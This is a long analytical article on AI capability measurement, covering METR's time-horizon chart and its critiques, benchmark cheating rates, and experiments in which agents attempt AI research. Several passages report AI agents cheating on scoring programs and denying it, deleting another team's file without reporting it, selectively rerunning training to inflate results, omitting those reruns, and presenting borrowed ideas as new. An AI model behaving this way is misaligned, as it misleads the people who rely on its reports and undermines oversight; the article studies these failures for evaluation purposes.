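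That is about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days TH1.1 gave for the period since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for the period since 2024. The new figure is good evidence that rapid growth continued, but it does not show a further speed-up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but the 2025 study found seven. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for recent years.

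| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range | TH1.1 |
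| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | – | TH2 |

The first four rows are METR's figures from January 2026, before the March correction. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have longer horizons here than in the worked example because the example used the old tasks.

The November update also tested work that a program cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way companies train models may partly explain these results. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a choice was good.

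Models also improved at designing tests. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. A design can apparently meet that bar without being one that METR's researchers would use. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet estimate a time horizon for judgment to compare with the one for coding.

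### Artificial tasks and uncertain human times

The harshest criticism of the chart is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Many of the tasks are unrealistic, and Witkin can quote METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program has to be able to score them, which rules out much of the work that calls for judgment. The AI has no colleagues or competitors, and resources are seldom scarce. Mistakes seldom have serious consequences, because an agent in a test can often try again after an error that would be a serious problem at work, such as deleting a customer's database.

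METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than paid work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result rather than relying on an automatic test. It also says the human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Companies' own research tasks are a separate question, and agents succeed at them less often.

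METR responds to the charge of irrelevance by pointing to similar exponential trends it found in other fields, though at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time predicted AI success poorly when METR tried the method on understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of office tasks. A time horizon means little where a task's length does not predict its difficulty. Length predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks, so the chart is informative about software, but that does not make it a forecast for every office job.

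Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample. This is a fair criticism of the exact hours, since four attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026) measured the effect on METR's results in a late-November analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the ranges around the horizons by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because counting only the people who succeeded makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

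The formula shows why the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths in hours. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice its correct length. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would shift upwards but keep its slope. Errors in the human times could change the slope only if the factor varied with the length of the task.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked for the data. The 26 long tasks with estimated times could also be a source of error. Going from GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.6 at 12 hours takes about 7.7 doublings, over a little less than three years. If the estimates made long tasks look twice as long as they are, while the short tasks were right, correcting them would remove one doubling and lengthen the doubling time from roughly 140 days to 160. That would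 matter to a forecaster, but most of the growth would remain.

### Whether 50% is too low a bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Mythos Preview, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main problem with generative AI is reliability. Nobody would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Marcus writes that if Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks at 50%, there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. METR's chart also covers only software tasks, and a software engineer's job may involve overseeing projects that last for months or years.

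Marcus is right about the headroom. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, well inside the range METR could measure. How much the lower bar of 50% matters depends on how long it takes to check the work. A programmer who can run a test in a minute may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, because a failure wastes little time. If checking takes a day, the same agent may be more trouble than it is worth.

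But the 80% figures have been climbing too. Opus 4.5 managed 27 minutes in late 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours roughly half a year later. The tasks changed in between, so the ninefold rise is approximate, but it is still good evidence that AI has become more reliable as well as more capable.

Marcus would also like to see figures for 95% and 99%. The formula can produce them, but they are unreliable. With the slopes worked out above, Opus 4.5 would have a 95% horizon of about two minutes and GPT-5 nearly four, so Opus 4.5 would be less reliable on short tasks despite its longer 50% horizon. That probably reflects uncertainty in the slopes more than any real difference. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. If the scoring wrongly rejects correct answers on 2 tasks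 in 100, even a perfect agent cannot score 99%. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which is a reasonable guess.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal gains

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI. They used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for the systems that tried it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes a human. Difficulty rose with human time over most task lengths, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI that could do the 2-minute tasks could also do many of the 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5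 hours.

This mostly changes the estimates for older systems. The largest changes were for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, far below those of today's leading models, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published ranges. A jump from 4 minutes to 15 looks like almost two doublings on the chart but may have been a small improvement. Nguyen and Fithian's method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the version they used for comparison, on all twelve of their measures.

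They do not challenge the exponential growth itself, and one of their results supports a version of it. Their method also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, those scores nearly match METR's published horizons. METR's straight line may therefore reflect a real trend in AI ability at software tasks, even where the number of hours attached to it is inaccurate.

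The same problem could return at the top of the chart. Difficulty has tracked length reasonably well for tasks of up to about 30 hours, apart from the flat stretch, but it may not for tasks of a week or a month. If difficulty levelled off again, a small improvement could multiply the horizon several times over. If it rose steeply, a large improvement might barely move the horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the point about all measures of AI. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no scale of AI capability has steps of a known, constant size. Anyone who claims that progress is "exponential" or "hitting a wall" therefore needs to say which quantity is growing or stalling.

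### Passing by cheating

These measurements treat a passing score as proof that the agent did the task. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring rule instead, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Automatic scoring allows this because the program checks only what its author thought to check.

A modest amount of cheating can greatly inflate a measured horizon. If an agent with the slope of Opus 4.5 passes half of all five-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes are cheats, its success rate without the cheats is 40%. Assuming cheating inflates the odds of passing by the same factor at every task length, the agent's 50% horizon without the cheats is about two and a half hours, so ten percentage points of false passes doubled the measured horizon. This happens because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small error in the success rate corresponds to a large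 error in length.

METR tries to remove such passes. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. This process makes METR's figures more trustworthy than a raw pass rate from a benchmark nobody has inspected, but it depends on reviewers noticing the problem, which probably gets harder as runs get longer and agents get better.

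Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a cheating rate for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Most of the figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the one for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself.

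| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Subtracting these percentages from a time horizon would be a mistake, because Gray Swan uses different tasks from METR and defines cheating more broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That is bad behaviour, but it is different from fooling a scoring program. An agent may also cheat more on a hard task that it cannot finish honestly than on an easy one.

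The table is still useful for comparing benchmark scores. The two Google models' cheating rates differ by nearly 55 percentage points, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how far to trust a score. If one model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than half, equal pass rates on a benchmark that isn't checked for cheating could hide a large difference in ability.

### What to check before quoting a horizon

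A time horizon should be reported with its success rate. METR's results give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate, but about half an hour at 80%. The task suite and date should be included too, because METR revises its figures. The software that runs the tests also affects the estimates. When METR switched to a different system, its estimate on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o and rose from 122 minutes to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

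It also matters whether a horizon was measured or inferred. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred those figures from Anthropic's capabilities index. Such estimates rest on a rule of thumb that a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The rule may be a good one, but these estimates are subject to errors in both the index and METR's chart, and no agent attempted a 40-hour task to produce them. A model missing from METR's list did not necessarily do badly, because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. When METR last updated the TH1.1 page in May 2026, it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

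The reliability of a very long horizon depends on how many tasks of that length the suite contained, how many of those tasks people had completed while being timed, and whether anyone had checked the passing runs for cheating. Comparing two models also requires their uncertainty ranges. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are almost two hours apart in the TH1.1 figures, but their ranges overlap from about three hours to eight.

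In spring 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project about 12 hours, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Shortening this to "AI can now do 12 hours of human work" omits the odds, the kind of work, the person's unfamiliarity with the project, and the uncertainty.

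## Testing AI agents on whole research questions

METR can measure a time horizon because a program scores most of its tasks. Automatic scoring also helps the agent. If the job is to make a program run faster, the agent can time each version, keep the best one and try again, hundreds of times if necessary. Kirgis and colleagues list several recent experiments in which agents working this way beat skilled people, for instance at optimising the training of small language models. AI has also proved famous conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

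Much research has no such score. A researcher has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, and notice when an approach has failed. Choosing a bad dataset on the first day can make a week of flawless experiments worthless without triggering an error message. An agent's success on short, checkable tasks is therefore an uncertain guide to how it would handle a whole project.

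Developers can submit AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewing is noisy and nobody has to report the rejections. In 2026 researchers tried several other approaches, which differ mainly in how much feedback the agent gets while it works.

### Shadow evaluations

The experiment with two unpublished papers was a shadow evaluation, in which a paper's authors grade an agent's attempt at their own question as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues took their two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data.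 The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for rented chips, its own virtual computer and web access. It could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to three outside reviewing tools. The authors gave the persona paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a six-point scale.

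Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better. Their median was 30%, so most expected the rejections. They were much too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents fixed every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, and carried out hundreds of experiments.

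The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since the failure of a few signals does not show that every other signal would fail.

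The agents did not correct course when criticized. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both also gave too much weight to an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Neither agent started again, although both could afford to. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review.

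Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too early in pilot runs. They then added a rule that the agent should explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient, but the problem persisted.

The design's biggest gap is that no person attempted the same questions under the same limits. The original researchers had months and used far more computing power, so a good researcher with six days might have had their paper rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the graders objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not to the number of experiments, and that the agents left most of their budget unspent. This is good reason to think that more time would not have prevented the rejections, but it doesn't show how far behind a person the agents were.

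The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had a solution of their own that they might have preferred. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the project's leaders are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely. They disclosed this, recruited collaborators who disagreed, and released the reviews.

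Kirgis and colleagues reran the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run in the company's Codex software. The model made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a dataset with real changes, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new.

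### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that uses a numerical measure instead of graders' opinions. Agents try to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Their results were compared with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had a strong existing method to improve on and thousands of dollars' worth of computing (3,000 hours on a graphics chip).

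An agent's result is the share of SDPO's gain over that existing method that its own method achieves. If the old method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that came from outside the method, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5 made essentially no progress, with a share of 2% in the full report (Owen, 2026).

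Fable 5's 2% in Epoch AI's test may be too low. Kirgis and colleagues could not test the model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, they partly explain the low score.

Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. This makes a useless method look helpful, because scores vary by chance from run to run. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Both agents recognised this in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. Both agents also presented borrowed ideas as new in their write-ups.

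In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in the final papers, and the agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The comparison is loose because the models and instructions differed, but InnovationEval also gave the agents a number to beat, so they had a result to inflate. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all the research of an agent that misreports results, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

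By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The agents in the shadow evaluations could keep experiments running without help, but getting a new training method to perform well evidently takes further skill, even when the agent already has the idea.

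InnovationEval covers a single invention, which Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded. Most human attempts to improve on a strong method fail too, so matching SDPO is harder than matching a typical researcher with the same chips. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

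### What the same money buys from people and from agents

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares agents with human researchers. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and people would achieve more on a larger one. The measure relies on the assumption that agents find easy gains cheaply but run out of ideas sooner than people do. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, the horizon would no longer exist.

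METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR explained in an earlier note (2026) that such contests are useful because the task resembles real AI research and the record of past improvements gives a rough idea of how much human effort each one took.

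To estimate the price of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every improvement from the code and discussion, and its estimates came to 10 hours for each 1%. For the six improvements from the interviews, the contributors' estimates were 1.58 times the model's. Scaling up by that factor gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

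METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. At the expected human labour cost of $2,500 for each 1%, a horizon of $3,300 means that Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster by the time it had spent that much. By the end of its run it had reached about 1.5%, compared with the 4% expected from $10,000 of human labour.

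The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples from the middle row to the bottom row, but the corresponding improvement only rises from 1.3% to 1.4%. The agent's curve is nearly flat by then, so a small change in the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The size of the improvement is therefore the safer number to quote.

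METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which the estimate leaves out. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per improvement in the interviews. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons. Cheaper experiments would too, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts they would change the horizon dramatically.

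However, the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

Price matters when interpreting other reports about the same contest. Kirgis and colleagues cite the company Prime Intellect, which reported in May that its agents had beaten a human baseline in a NanoGPT speedrun. That can be true even if the agents are still a poor way to spend the next $10,000. METR's figures cover only agents working alone, though, and a person using an agent might do better than either a person or an agent alone.

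### Research with a measurable target

AI's best result came from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures of language models. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and deception, in which it states something it internally represents as false.

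For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, write it up, train a small open model for about half an hour, and receive a score. It could then look at what the other agents had tried and propose something better. For each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

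The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the values together before taking a root, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting a scoring rule. They beat the original models on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to score well on particular tests. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which a monitor found cheating.

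For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human ideas after an average of six hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

The agents had an advantage because they tried between 44 and 221 methods on each failure and saw a score every time, while the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. The researchers' ideas also covered only seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is limited, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

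In a second experiment, agents that started from a researcher's idea and then improved it did no better than agents that chose their own starting point. This shows how much the repeated testing mattered. An experienced researcher's first idea seems to help little when an agent can test another in half an hour on one chip.

Chen and colleagues also compare costs, putting an agent at about $4 an hour and a researcher at $150, but the $4 covers only the use of the model. In a similar project in April, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent research. That is about $22 an hour including the cost of training, still well below the cost of a researcher. Anthropic's agents were looking for ways to train a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and they closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers.

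### Judging research proposals

People had already done an important part of Anthropic's project by choosing the failures and building the benchmarks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can judge which AI safety projects are worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five.

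Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, managed 60%, and the rest were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a test with 92 independent questions, guessing would produce a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. Since Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, one of them could easily have reached 60% by luck. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence of real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60%, and more reasoning produced a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other models tested this way improved in both formats.

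Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told to ignore. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

Experts' opinions are also an imperfect standard. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. A larger benchmark would reduce the statistical noise. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions, but it uses reviewers' scores as labels, so it also measures agreement with people.

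Poor judgment is a particular concern in safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing this work to agents could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Researchers can use a benchmark to catch a bad fix for sycophancy, but they have no similar way to catch a bad argument about how a future system will behave.

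### Why the results differ

The shadow evaluations and Anthropic's project fit a pattern in which agents succeed when a computer can score the work and fail when it can't. But agents made little progress on InnovationEval and the speedrun, which also had numerical targets. The amount of earlier human work on the problem may account for the difference.

| Test | Feedback during the work | Starting point | Outcome |
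|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researchers | A score after half an hour of training | Small models with large failures left to fix | Beat untested human ideas |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time, measured in minutes | Two years of public optimisation | Better value than people up to $3,300 at most |
| InnovationEval | Scores from training runs | A strong existing method | 15% of the human gain at best |
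| Shadow evaluations | AI reviews of drafts | An open question | Two rejections |

Agents did best when feedback was fast and reliable and many easy improvements remained. These conditions may explain the results, but this is only a hypothesis because the tests also differed in their models, budgets and software. Running the same agent on an old speedrun record and a recent one would test part of this hypothesis. However, when METR started from an old record, it found that models had prior knowledge of some improvements made after it.

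All of this evidence comes from very few cases: two unpublished papers, one training method, one speedrun and ten failures in small models. Adding more would take a lot of computing and staff time. The team behind the shadow evaluations spent over a hundred hours reading logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of that team. Stronger models have also replaced the ones tested, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

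### Whether judgment will improve as engineering did

Optimists reply that people recently said the same about engineering. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, points to the growth of METR's time horizon and argues that AI has already automated a major component of AI research. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal essay, extends the argument to judgment. Its author had thought research taste was too hard to put into words for a model to learn, but was persuaded otherwise by an Anthropic article on AI building itself.

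The tests give some support for this. In pilot runs of the shadow evaluations without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced papers too poor to send to the graders. With more reasoning, it wrote a literature review that impressed the graders. Companies also report that agents are working with less direction. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That percentage can be misleading, however, because one decision about what to study may matter more than many about how to proceed.

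The optimists' reply is open to doubt because engineering improved under unusually good conditions, where training could reward code that passed its tests. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI could reliably recognise good research, its verdicts could serve as a similar reward for research. The AI reviewers in their experiments kept rejecting bad papers, but they were given no good ones, so they may reject everything. Giving them the two original human papers would be an easy first check.

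Progress might also continue without better judgment if companies can get far enough by improving whatever they can measure. AI as Normal Technology doubts that this would lead to broad self-improvement, and adds that chips and real-world data might limit progress even if agents learned to do open-ended research. It does expect rapid near-term gains in the speed and efficiency of AI systems, where measurements show which version is better.

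## Comparing test results with real work

In the tests described so far, researchers chose each task to see whether an AI could do it. In real work, the request may be vague or impossible, a tool may be broken, and the person who asked decides whether the result is good enough to use. Putting more effort into making tests realistic doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build GDPval, a benchmark of job tasks from across the US economy, but Epoch AI considers such benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

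A more direct check is to count how often AI succeeds at tasks that people gave it because they wanted the result. OpenAI published figures of this kind in September 2026 and updated them in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam describes the September figures as the first such detailed data from inside an AI company.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

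Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with success rates from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover a single task, while others cover a broad category.

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
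|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

No automatic test could score most of this work, so for its September report OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 unclear cases. The reported success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

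The September figures also counted successes in which a researcher helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed alone, so joining the two reports' charts into one trend would be a mistake.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Both can be true because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. But someone who read only the announcement would probably expect a much higher success rate.

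### How the choice of tasks moves the figures

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and they learn from experience what the agents are good at. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

For example, suppose researchers delegate only the monitoring of training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for serving models, where they succeed 25%. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If its share grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either job.

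Changes in the tasks people give AI can also hide progress. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time. Grouping tasks by length partly corrects for this shift, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers gave a better model harder three-hour tasks, the success rate for tasks of that length might stay flat even though the model had improved.

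One remedy is to calculate a success rate for each type of task and weight those rates by the mix of tasks in March. A better one is to save a sample of March's tasks and have the October model attempt them. Either would show more clearly how much the agents had improved, although the sample would gradually become less typical of what researchers need.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research work, with tasks weighted by human working time, as The Rundown AI explains. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate, so we can't tell from the two percentages which company has automated more.

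### Why researchers use agents that often fail

At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from about half a workday in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

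An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot. At the peak of a typical day, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. But failures aren't always easy to spot. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, and researchers complained about "AI slop".

Researchers also said that people came up with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but a success rate on delegated tasks would probably not capture this kind of contribution.

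### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

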